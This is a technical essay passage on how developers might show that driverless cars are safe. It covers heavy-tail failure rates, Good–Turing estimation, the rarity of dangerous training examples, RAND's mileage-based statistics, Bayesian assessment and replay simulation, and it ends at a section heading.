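A service that provided half a million trips a week and stranded a car once in every 10,000 trips would succeed on 99.99 percent of its trips and still strand 50 cars a week, or about seven a day. If the trips averaged five miles, the fleet would drive 2.5 million miles a week. At the 2013 rates for human drivers, that much driving would result in about five reported crashes a week and one death every 37 weeks. Strandings would be by far the most common failure the public saw.

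Disengagements are more informative about strandings than about crashes, because a takeover that would never have led to a crash may still mark a point where the car could not have continued alone. If all of Waymo's early disengagements had left a car stranded, the same service would have had about 490 strandings a week, or roughly one in every thousand trips. Reducing that to 50 would take one more nine of reliability, about a tenfold improvement. Some of those takeovers were surely unnecessary, so the real gap may have been smaller. The gap for deaths was much larger, at around four orders of magnitude.

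Some strandings only inconvenience a passenger, while others obstruct emergency crews, as some did in San Francisco. The weekly average also doesn't show how many cars are stranded at the same time. A few recovery crews can handle fifty strandings spread across a city over a week. If a power cut or a flooded road strands all fifty cars at once, they may block the roads through a district just when ambulances need to use them.

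## Can a developer reach safety by fixing failures one at a time?

The obvious way to make a car fail less often is to drive it until something goes wrong, fix the cause, and repeat. Programmers make most large software this way. In a discussion of *What's hard about long tails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant replies that such software stays full of bugs but is valuable anyway, because it does not need to be highly reliable. Driverless cars do need to be highly reliable, and whether this method can make them so depends on how many kinds of failure remain to be found and, even more, on how many each fix removes.

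### Two cars with the same failure rate

Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary cars that each run into an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. Each car then gets a billion miles of testing, which Koopman estimates is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

Two cars might each encounter a surprise once every 1 million miles on average. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring about once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles, it encounters each kind about ten times, so its developers find practically all of them and, with luck, fix them. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring about once every 100 billion miles. Over the same billion miles, its developers find only about 1 percent of them. Fixing those nearly one thousand kinds raises the average distance between surprises to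 only 1.01 million miles.

| Test miles | Car with 100 kinds: kinds found | Miles between surprises afterwards | Car with 100,000 kinds: kinds found | Miles between surprises afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 1.1 million | 10 | 1.0001 million |
| 100 million | 63 | 2.7 million | 100 | 1.001 million |
| 1 billion | almost certainly all | 22 billion | 995 | 1.01 million |

After 10 million miles, both teams would have made about ten repairs, and neither could tell which car it had. Koopman calls the obstacle facing the car with 100,000 kinds of failure the heavy tail ceiling, although that car would still improve very slowly. It would become ten times safer after 230 billion test miles, nearly as many as all drivers in the United States cover in a month.

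The international safety standard ISO 21448 includes a more careful version of the same method. Developers build a growing catalogue of the events that trigger dangerous behaviour and deal with each one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail it may cost too much to discover enough of these events, even if all the evidence about the known ones suggests the car is safe enough to release.

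### The failure rate after T miles

Suppose that situations of kind *i* come up λᵢ times per mile, at random, and that the developers repair each kind for good the first time they see it. The chance that kind *i* has not come up in *T* miles is exp(−λᵢT). Every kind still unfound adds λᵢ to the failure rate, so the expected rate left after *T* miles is

R(T) = Σ λᵢ exp(−λᵢT)

For the car with 100,000 kinds, λᵢT is 0.01 after a billion miles. Since exp(−0.01) is 0.99, the rate has dropped by 1 percent, as Koopman's figure implies.

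Kinds of surprise that come up often add little to R(T), because the developers have probably found them, and kinds that hardly ever come up also add little. The kinds that add most come up about once in *T* miles, and each of those adds 1/(eT), where e is about 2.72. After a billion miles, no single kind adds more than one surprise per 2.7 billion miles on average. A car that still had a surprise every million miles at that point must have started with at least 2,700 kinds. Frequent failures after a lot of driving and repair are therefore a sign that the list of kinds was very long.

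The formula is optimistic in assuming that developers notice every surprise, that their first repair always works, and that it breaks nothing else. If a repair worked only half the time, and developers tried again whenever the situation came back, the same progress would take twice the miles. The formula also counts a scraped bumper and a death equally. It is pessimistic in assuming that a repair removes only the kind of situation that prompted it.

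### What came up only once

Developers do not know the λᵢ or even how many kinds there are, but they can estimate R(T) from their own log. The chance that kind *i* has come up exactly once in *T* miles is λᵢT exp(−λᵢT). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number that have come up exactly once, which equals T·R(T). Developers can therefore count the kinds that appear exactly once in the log and divide by the miles driven to estimate the rate at which the car will run into kinds that nobody has found. Statisticians call this Good–Turing estimation, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

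After a billion miles, the log for the car with 100,000 kinds of failure would list about 995 kinds, 990 of them seen once and 5 more than once. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives the correct rate of new kinds, one per 1.01 million miles. In the log for the car with 100 kinds, nearly every kind would have come up several times. The logs would already look quite different after 100 million miles. The car with 100 kinds would have logged about 63 of them, 37 only once, while the car with 100,000 would have logged about 100, practically all only once.

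To use this method, developers have to keep counting a kind of situation after the repair, even when the car handles it without incident, or else every kind will seem to have come up only once. They also have to decide what counts as one kind. A fire engine and a school bus, each parked in a traffic lane, could be two kinds seen once each or one kind seen twice. They are one kind if a single repair covers both, which the developers may not know. The estimate is least reliable when the count is small, which is when a company would most like to rely on it. It also applies only to roads and conditions like those in the log, so a log from Phoenix would not give the rate of new surprises in Boston.

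### If some kinds are much rarer than others

Within each of Koopman's cars, all the kinds are equally rare, but on real roads some are surely much rarer than others. A common way to model this is to rank the kinds from most to least frequent and let frequency fall as a power of rank, so that the *i*-th kind has frequency λᵢ = c·i^(−a), with *a* greater than 1. The tail gets heavier as *a* gets closer to 1.

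After *T* miles, the developers have found most of the kinds that come up more than once in *T* miles and few of the rarer ones. The boundary is the rank *n* where c·n^(−a)·T = 1, so *n* grows as T^(1/a). The frequencies of all the kinds beyond rank *n* add up to about c·n^(1−a)/(a−1), so R(T) falls as T^(−(1−1/a)). Making the car ten times safer therefore takes 10^(a/(a−1)) times as many miles.

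| *a* | R(T) falls as | Miles needed for a tenfold gain | Kinds repaired for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | T^(−2/3) | 32 times as many | 3 times as many |
| 2 | T^(−1/2) | 100 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 1.5 | T^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 1.25 | T^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as many | 10,000 times as many |

Suppose a developer has driven 10 million miles and now encounters one surprise per million miles. If *a* = 2, it would have to drive a billion miles in total to reduce that rate to one per 10 million miles. If *a* = 1.25, it would have to drive a trillion, about a third of what Americans drive in a year, and its engineers would have made 10,000 times as many repairs as they had after the first 10 million miles.

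Nobody has measured *a* for driving, or shown that the frequencies follow a power law. Koopman's slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Ordinary things can combine in many ways, which is a good reason to expect a heavy tail, but it doesn't give a value for *a*. That value matters because fixing failures one at a time would fit a large company's budget if *a* were 2, but would be impossibly expensive if it were 1.25.

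### What a fleet adds

A developer can send each repair to every car it runs, so *T* counts the miles of the whole fleet. A fleet that drove 5 million miles a week would reach a billion miles in just under four years, but it would need almost 900 years to drive the 230 billion that would make Koopman's car with 100,000 kinds ten times safer.

Cars with human drivers can supply far more miles. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles that use the company's technology. At 10,000 miles a year each, those vehicles would cover 230 billion miles in about three years. But the company's self-driving software isn't driving them, so an unusual scene in the uploads reveals a failure only if somebody works out that the software would have handled it badly.

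A fleet also meets more surprises as it expands, with the total growing as T·R(T), or T^(1/a). If a fleet doubled its total mileage every year and *a* were 2, surprises per mile would fall by 29 percent a year while the total number of surprises rose by 41 percent. Koopman attributes the recent growth in concern about robotaxis to more cars driving more miles in more cities. Incidents could therefore appear in the news more often even as each car gets safer.

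Roads also change. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many older sets of training images and which software would generally classify as pedestrians. If 100 new kinds of surprise appeared every year and each caused one incident before it was fixed, the fleet would settle at 100 incidents a year, however long it had been driving. A larger fleet would spread those incidents over more miles and so have fewer per mile.

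### Why rare events are hard to learn from

All of this assumes that developers need to see a situation only once to fix how the car handles it. That may be true of hand-written rules, but driverless cars rely heavily on neural networks, which may need a great many examples to learn from. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University call this problem the "curse of rarity". Dangerous events are so scarce that most driving data contain almost no information about them, which leaves too little to train on as well as to test with.

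At each step of training, a computer takes a batch of examples, works out how the network's internal numbers should change for each one, and applies the average change, called the gradient. If one example in a million involves danger, nearly every batch contains no dangerous examples. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) analyses a case in which the ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average but still add noise. If a fraction ρ of the examples are dangerous, the variance of the estimated gradient is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the ordinary examples' contributions were set to zero. With ρ at one in a million, training would need at least a million times as many examples to bring the variance down to that level.

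The problem gets harder as the car improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Liu and Feng write that common cases in driving often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual techniques for correcting such an imbalance handle ratios below a thousand to one. An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), explains that training on crashes alone is not enough. The car must also learn from near misses, and much of a crash recording may be useless because it shows the time before the danger appeared. The scarcity of dangerous events also hampers accelerated testing in simulation.

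The theorem depends on the strong assumption that an ordinary example changes the network about as much as a dangerous one. Liu and Feng think this is roughly true early in training. Later, once the network has mastered ordinary driving, it might learn little from ordinary examples, which would then add little noise.

The noise may persist because many ordinary scenes have several right answers, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, while the recording contains only the one the driver chose (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*). Each such recording pushes even a perfect network slightly towards left or right. In the paper's model, the useful signal from a situation with frequency *p* grows in proportion to *pT*, where *T* is the number of examples, while the accumulated noise grows as √*T*. The signal therefore stands out only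 after a number of examples proportional to 1/*p*², whereas fixing the failure the first time the situation appears would take about 1/*p*.

This halves the exponent for the power-law tail. A tenfold gain would take 10,000 times as much data at *a* = 2 and 10 billion times as much at *a* = 1.25. Both writers work for Mobileye, which makes self-driving systems and promotes its own remedy for the problem. They derived the result for a very small artificial network and allowed the correct answers for different rare examples to be unrelated. That assumption excludes the main reason for thinking that the tail might be manageable, which is that what a network learns from one rare example could help it with another.

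Liu and Feng argue that the real problem is rarity and that the shape of the tail is not essential. Their theorem supports this for the noise in training, because the result depends only on the overall share of dangerous examples. But shape matters a great deal for finding and repairing failures. Koopman's two cars start with equally rare surprises but differently shaped tails, and a billion miles of testing makes one about 22,000 times safer and the other 1 percent safer.

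### One repair for many kinds

The best reply to Koopman's calculation is that learned software generalises. A network that has learned to stop for people in yellow raincoats may also stop for people in orange ones, even if nobody collected examples of orange raincoats. Suppose the 100,000 kinds of failure in Koopman's car fall into groups of equal size, and one repair removes a whole group.

| Kinds removed by one repair | Families to find | Miles between surprises after a billion test miles |
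|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 22 billion |

If each repair fixes a family of 1,000 kinds of failure, the car with 100,000 kinds behaves exactly like the car with 100. Families of ten make little difference. The dispute about the ceiling therefore depends on how many kinds of failure a typical repair fixes, and in this example a modest amount of generalisation is not enough.

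Koopman accepted part of this reply from the start. He granted in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that developers can use road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations. But he argued that cars would still have to handle new situations well and detect when they were facing a surprise, because fixing failures as they occurred on the road might never be enough.

*Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) works out when it is better to repair whole families of scenarios than single ones. In its model, a system starts with *M* scenarios that it cannot handle and meets one of them at random in each round. After a failure, the developers attempt one repair, which succeeds with probability *p*. Repairing everything one scenario at a time takes (M/p)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) rounds on average. Much of that time is spent on the last few scenarios,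 because the system rarely meets them. If the scenarios form *K* families and each successful repair covers a whole family, *K* replaces *M* in the formula.

If there are 1,000 scenarios and each repair works half the time, fixing them one at a time takes about 15,000 rounds. If developers instead try to repair families of ten scenarios at once, but succeed only one time in twenty, they still need about 10,400 rounds, so the broader method helps little. With families of 100 and the same low success rate, they need about 590. These figures show how many rounds developers would save if they could repair large families, but not whether such families exist on the road.

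### What developers claim, and what others have seen

Mobileye says it can find families of similar scenarios automatically. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. Software might get this scene wrong every time, but ordinary training reduces the average error, and the scene is too rare to change that average much. The paper proposes training to reduce the error on whichever class of scenario has the highest average error across many variations.

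A Mobileye tool called Meteor examines a failure and suggests a cause in words, such as the software missing people whose legs or heads are hidden. It then searches recorded driving for similar scenes, such as people partly hidden by a car bonnet, and checks whether the software fails on those too. If it does, the scenes become training material. A second tool, Genario, produces artificial video of the same problem in snow, glare or darkness.

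In principle this addresses both difficulties, since it removes most of the ordinary examples that obscure the signal and makes each repair cover more situations. But Mobileye's articles give no failure rates from before and after, so they don't yet show that the method works. Meteor also starts from failures in data the company already has, so it misses any family that has never appeared there. Mobileye sets aside "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that it considers them impossible to train against, and in a heavy tail those could make up a good part of the remaining risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the tail "enumerable" with the right tools, while Mobileye's companion article describes environments with "effectively infinite variation". Both can be true only if the endless variations fall into a manageable number of families.

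Waymo also claims that it no longer simply waits for failures. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that a few large models trained on vast datasets work better than many specialised ones. The company concedes that it can't find every edge case on the road. It looks for some in simulation first, and uses an automated critic to search for poor driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week.

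Waymo has also added a separate layer of software that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This check could stop the car from hitting an object that nobody had anticipated, so it might cover a very large family of rare situations. It would help less when the car has to interpret what something means, as with the stop sign in a construction worker's hand. Waymo cites its overall safety record in support of its methods, but even a very good record would not show how much was due to generalisation rather than good sensors, cautious driving or human help.

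Little evidence comes from outside these companies. Chang and colleagues, most of whom work for NVIDIA, itself a supplier of self-driving technology, describe a fatal 2023 collision with a parked fire engine. They infer from the lack of later reports that the developer probably fixed that scenario. In 2025 the same driving system had a potentially fatal crash with a parked school bus. They conclude that the fix had not carried over to a situation that was the same in every way that mattered. The example is telling, but it is only one, and it depends on a guess about what the developer had fixed.

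Koopman is even more pessimistic. He writes that retraining sometimes fails even on the situation it was meant to fix. He is also suspicious of networks that go directly from sensor data to driving decisions, because it is hard to work out which training examples would correct a faulty behavior.

Google's early disengagement reports are weak evidence to the contrary. In the second reporting year, its cars increased their total mileage by roughly half. If developers had been repairing a power-law tail one kind of failure at a time, the extra driving could have cut the failure rate by about a third at most, however light the tail. The disengagement rate fell by about three quarters. Repairs that each covered many kinds of failure would explain this, but so would better sensors or differences in routes and in how disengagements were counted. These were also early failures, many of them probably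 common, so the drop does not establish that repairs also prevent much rarer ones.

Developers can test directly whether a fix generalises by retraining a car on pictures of fire engines and then trying it on school buses and tow trucks that they kept out of its training. The result would still be only an estimate. Abrecht and colleagues, who work for the car-parts supplier Bosch, note that developers have only a sample of the world to train and test with, and that this sample may differ systematically from the roads where the car will drive. Developers also can't hold back kinds of situations they don't yet know about.

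## How many miles would prove a driverless car safe?

The most direct evidence of a driverless car's safety is how often it crashes on the road, because that count includes crashes from dangers its developers didn't think of and so couldn't test for. But deaths are so rare that it takes an enormous distance to tell a safe car from a dangerous one. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance in 2016, using the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

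### Driving without a death

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile and R = 1 − F the chance of getting through the mile without one. A car then has a chance Rⁿ of driving n miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock look for the distance at which this chance falls to 5 percent for a car exactly as deadly as human drivers. If a real car covers that distance without a death, either it is safer than human drivers or it has had the kind of luck that comes one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence. For a confidence level C, the distance is

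n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and F = 0.0000000109, n is 275 million miles.

When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is approximately −F, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so n is very nearly 3/F, which is known as the rule of three. To show with 95 percent confidence that something happens less than once in N miles on average, the cars must drive 3N miles without it happening. Human drivers averaged 92 million miles between deaths, so the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without one. Raising the confidence level to 99 percent increases the multiplier from 3 to 4.6 and the distance to 422 million miles. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for components, and at that level 64 million miles would be enough.

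Many good cars would fail this test. A car twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22 percent chance of completing them without one. A car 80 percent safer than human drivers would still fail almost half the time. Such failures are possible because the 95 percent confidence level only limits how often a bad car passes.

### Measuring the rate and showing an improvement

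Kalra and Paddock also calculate how far cars that do have fatal crashes would have to drive for their death rate to be measured precisely. If a fleet has had *x* deaths, chance makes that number uncertain by about √x, so at 95 percent confidence the death rate is known to within a fraction 1.96/√x. Reducing that margin to 20 percent requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number. Halving the margin to 10 percent would require four times as many deaths and miles.

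Showing that a car is better than human drivers is harder still if it is only a little better. Let H be the human death rate and λ the car's true rate, 20 percent lower. The distance needed is

n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ))²

Here z₁ is 1.645, which means a car that is no better than human drivers has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. z₂ sets the power of the test, which is the chance that a better car will pass. With z₂ = 0 the power is 50 percent and the distance is 5 billion miles. With z₂ = 0.842 the power is 80 percent and the distance is 11.3 billion miles, during which about 99 people would die. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so smaller improvements take many more miles to prove. For a car 5 percent safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock get 215 billion miles, which they call "almost ludicrous".

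Injuries and crashes are far more common, so it takes far fewer miles to measure their rates. The times in brackets assume a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter.

| What the developer wants to show, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles (1.4 years) | 3.9 million (a week) | 1.6 million (3 days) |
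| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion (44 years) | 125 million (7.5 months) | 51 million (3 months) |
| Rate 20 percent below the human rate, with 80 percent power | 11.3 billion (57 years) | 161 million (10 months) | 65 million (4 months) |

Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, or 22 million miles a year. The fleet would need 12.5 years, 400 years and more than 500 years to drive the three distances they calculated for deaths. Waymo had driven 220.6 million rider-only miles by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million three months later. At that pace, it drives about nine times as far in a year as RAND's hypothetical fleet. If Waymo doubled its mileage every year, its total would reach 11.3 billion miles in the sixth year.

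RAND's main conclusion still holds. Kalra and Paddock argued that developers could not drive far enough to prove their cars safe before releasing them, and Waymo is collecting its miles while running a public service. Gathering the evidence now takes years instead of centuries, but developers still don't have it when they decide whether to release their cars.

### When the expected number of deaths is small

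The formulas for measuring a rate and showing an improvement approximate the number of deaths with a normal distribution, or bell curve. Kalra and Paddock recommend this approximation only when the expected number of deaths exceeds 30. At 80 percent power, the improvement formula meets this condition only for cars up to about 31 percent safer than human drivers, although their graph continues to much larger improvements.

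For a car 80 percent safer, the formula gives 177 million miles. That figure must be too low, because even a perfect record over that distance gives only 85 percent confidence that a car is better than human drivers, which is not enough to pass the test.

The remedy is to use exact Poisson probabilities, which describe counts of rare, independent events. If μ deaths are expected, the chance of exactly k is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. A developer can decide in advance to accept up to two deaths, then choose a distance over which a car as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of so few. That distance is about 580 million miles, where μ = 6.30. For the car that is 80 percent safer, μ is 1.26 over the same distance, and the chance of two or fewer deaths is about 87 percent. Of the figures here and in the table, only the 275 million miles for a record with no deaths comes from RAND's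 study. The rest are new calculations using its benchmark.

| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Chance of passing if 80 percent safer | Chance of passing if 50 percent safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 55 percent | 22 percent |
| 1 | 435 million | 75 percent | 31 percent |
| 2 | 578 million | 87 percent | 39 percent |
| 3 | 711 million | 93 percent | 46 percent |

At 50 million miles a quarter, a fleet would drive 580 million miles in just under three years. So it could plausibly prove a very large improvement by driving, but proving a modest improvement would still take billions of miles. The developer has to fix the number of allowed deaths before starting, because one that kept driving until the total looked good would pass bad cars more than 5 percent of the time.

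Regulators could also accept a non-inferiority test, which Kalra and Paddock mention. The developer would only have to show that the car is not worse than human drivers by more than a small margin. With a 10 percent margin, a car that is really 20 percent safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles instead of 11.3 billion. For a car that is 80 percent safer, the same margin only reduces the requirement from 580 million miles to about 525 million. The test mostly helps cars that are slightly better than human drivers, and it would also pass some that are slightly worse.

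### What the formulas take for granted

All of these calculations treat the human death rate as a known number. Kalra and Paddock point out that one year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, that police records miss many injuries and crashes, and that human driving changes. The death rate in 1994 was 1.73 per 100 million miles, well above the rate in 2013. They suggest treating the benchmark as uncertain too, which would require even more miles.

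Sampling error in the human death rate is the least of these problems. With 32,719 deaths in 2013, chance variation changes the rate by only about 1 percent. Waymo makes a similar point about airbag crashes, where its margin of error hardly changes once the human drivers in the comparison have covered more than 100 million miles. The choice of benchmark matters much more. At the death rates NHTSA estimated for early 2026, the rule of three requires about 190 million death-free miles if the benchmark is Mississippi and about 610 million if it is Massachusetts.

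The formulas also assume that each mile carries the same risk and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. A fleet tested in dry weather may have a different death rate in snow. If a faulty map or a power cut causes several cars to fail on the same day, their crashes are not independent. A run of good miles is then weaker evidence than the formulas imply.

The assumption most at odds with how developers work is that the car stays the same throughout testing. Developers fix faults and retrain their networks as they test, so the car changes before it completes the 275 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a claim about reliability only if they use the same version of the software. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that after an update, earlier miles, real or simulated, "may no longer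 indicate safety quality". According to *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, new equipment and new service areas can also weaken past data as evidence.

### Does every update reset the count?

If every software update restarted the mile count, a developer could probably never prove a low death rate by driving. A fleet that drove 50 million miles a quarter and got new software every month would cover about 17 million miles with each version. Human drivers would average 0.18 deaths over that distance, so even a month without deaths would be very little evidence of a low death rate.

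Never resetting the count is dangerous too. If the fleet drove 275 million miles without a death and then received an update that made it ten times as deadly as human drivers, it would still have about a 16 percent chance of getting through the month without a death, and if it did, its record would look better than before.

A sensible rule lies in between and depends on how likely the update is to have made the car worse. Most updates change only part of the software, and a developer can compare the old and new versions in simulation before release. But small changes can have unexpected effects. Better driving software might even make the car less safe overall if a separate safety monitor was good at catching the old software's mistakes but is bad at catching the new software's mistakes.

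Waymo approves each software release separately and uses its road record afterwards to check whether the approval process works. This in effect counts updates rather than miles, and the rule of three applies to updates too. A developer that has made 30 updates, none of them harmful, can claim with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one in ten is harmful. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes about 300 harmless updates. The developer also has to recognise a harmful update, which is feasible for injuries. In a month of 17 million miles, human drivers would cause about 13 reported injuries, enough to reveal a much safer or much more dangerous version, but a month is far too short to detect a change in deaths.

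### Starting with some confidence in the car

A 95 percent confidence level does not mean the car has a 95 percent probability of being safe. To get that probability, an assessor has to combine the driving record with what was already known about the car, a method called Bayesian inference. Supporters of this method object that RAND's formulas use only a car's mileage, even though developers will have tested the car extensively before it goes on the road.

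A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody can justify so much detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as being 90 percent confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The calculation then uses the set of probabilities that gives the most pessimistic answer while still fitting that statement.

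In this example, the most pessimistic answer comes from assuming a 90 percent chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and a 10 percent chance that it is only just worse than them. An unsafe car is hardest to detect by driving when it is barely too dangerous. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 percent confidence, so they must slightly more than double. If *p* is the human death rate and ε is the developer's target rate, then *n* miles without a death multiply the odds by e^((p−ε)n). Reaching 19 to 1 takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure.

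| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer | Death-free miles needed for 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 95 percent | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 percent, and the same formula gives the other two. An assessor who starts at 95 percent needs no road miles. The method therefore shifts much of the burden of proof from road testing to the evidence for the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simulation, on how similar systems have performed, and on safety monitors simple enough to verify by conventional methods. This is reasonable for a monitor that stops the car, but it is much harder to see what would justify 90 percent confidence that a whole car is 100 times safer than human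 drivers. One of the researchers concedes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence held before it.

The advantage of starting with confidence in the car also disappears if somebody dies. With 90 percent starting confidence and one death, the same method requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, because a death would be very unlikely if the car were as safe as the assessor believed. RAND's approach, with exact Poisson counts, would require only 435 million miles after one death. After 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it would take 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, compared with 5 billion in RAND's calculation.

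Conservative Bayesian inference gives a precise figure for how many more miles a car needs after a software update. If a car has just completed its 69 million death-free miles when it receives new software, and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, it needs another 19 million, and at 80 percent confidence, another 170 million. At 50 million miles a quarter, those distances take about five weeks and ten months.

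So with 80 percent confidence in the update, the new version needs more miles than the original did. Zhao and colleagues explain that this is because the assessor had a strong belief about how safe the original was, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) develops this approach further. The usefulness of the approach depends on the developer having good reason to be 99 percent sure of the update instead of 80, and by the rule of three that would take a very long record of harmless updates.

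### Claiming less about the future

Developers could also make the more modest claim that a fleet will probably run for some further period without a mishap. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how long that period can be, given how long the fleet has already gone without one. If an assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the car has no dangerous design faults, a mishap-free period supports roughly 95 percent confidence in a further mishap-free period five times as long. For example, two months without a mishap would support that confidence in another ten for a fleet of fixed size.

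A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, a year without mishaps supports only about another year and a half of operation. A sudden increase in production shortens that period further, which gives regulators a numerical reason to limit how fast a fleet expands.

Again, much depends on the starting belief. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be very confident that a car for general use on public roads has no dangerous faults. For such cars they outline an extension that starts from some confidence that the chance of a mishap is very small, rather than zero. Their worked example uses a simpler approximation that holds only for the first stage of testing, about a million kilometres. Their method is better suited to vehicles with simple jobs in closed places, such as trucks in a mine. It could help a robotaxi company decide how many test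 cars to add next month, but it could not show that a large fleet will kill fewer people than human drivers do.

### Do smaller crashes predict deaths?

The remaining way to reduce the miles needed is to count something more common than deaths. When RAND's study came out, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, which would need only about a million miles. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will have them too. But these don't protect pedestrians, and how often crashes are fatal also depends on their speed and type.

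Safety researchers distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and deaths that have already happened, from leading indicators, which may warn of harm to come. Near misses and disengagements are leading indicators, and minor crashes can be leading indicators of deaths. Bishop and colleagues say the major concern is how leading indicators relate to actual safety. Zhao and colleagues consider trends in disengagements useful for planning tests but not a sound basis for safety claims.

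A count may also leave out important details, such as the type of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even when trying to be cautious.

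Waymo's own figures provide a rough check on whether injuries predict more serious harm. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The published differences imply that Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance, and about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58. If Waymo's injury crashes had been serious as often as the human ones, about 10 would have been serious instead of 3.

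The injury rate therefore correctly showed an improvement but understated its size. Part of the difference may come from reporting, since Waymo records minor injuries more completely than the police do, and its correction for this is only an estimate. The kinds of crash also differ. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of those in the human benchmark.

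A ratio of minor to serious crashes taken from human drivers therefore doesn't carry over to a driverless fleet. Using it made Waymo's cars look more dangerous than they were, but it could make a car look too safe if that car avoids small bumps and then does something unexpected and unsafe at high speed. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so the figures don't settle whether injuries predict deaths. A company could work out the ratio for its own fleet, but it would have to wait for further serious crashes. With three so far, an exact Poisson calculation gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 for the number expected over the same distance.

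## Can simulation stand in for road miles?

A developer can run thousands of copies of a car's software in simulation at once, without endangering anybody, and can put every new version through the same situations. This makes simulation an attractive alternative to driving the hundreds of millions of death-free miles that RAND's formulas require. It can replace a great deal of driving for dangers that the developer knows how to model, but it is much weaker on dangers that nobody thought to include.

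### Replaying recorded drives

The simplest method starts from the log of a real drive, which contains the sensor data and the movements of other road users. The developer runs new software on the log to see what the car would have done, then changes a detail and runs it again. One recorded near miss can supply hundreds of variations, such as a pedestrian stepping out half a second earlier or the car ahead braking harder.

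Replaying a recorded drive gets harder once the new software behaves differently from the original. If the car slows down where the original did not, the recorded car behind it keeps its original speed and may drive straight through it. The developer then has to replace the recorded road users with models that react, and the accuracy of the result is limited by how realistic those models are.

Replays can also show what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. These simulated outcomes can make up much of a company's record. Waymo's cars covered 6.1 million miles in 2019, and *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports 47 contacts for that year. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 in simulation.

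### Libraries of scenarios

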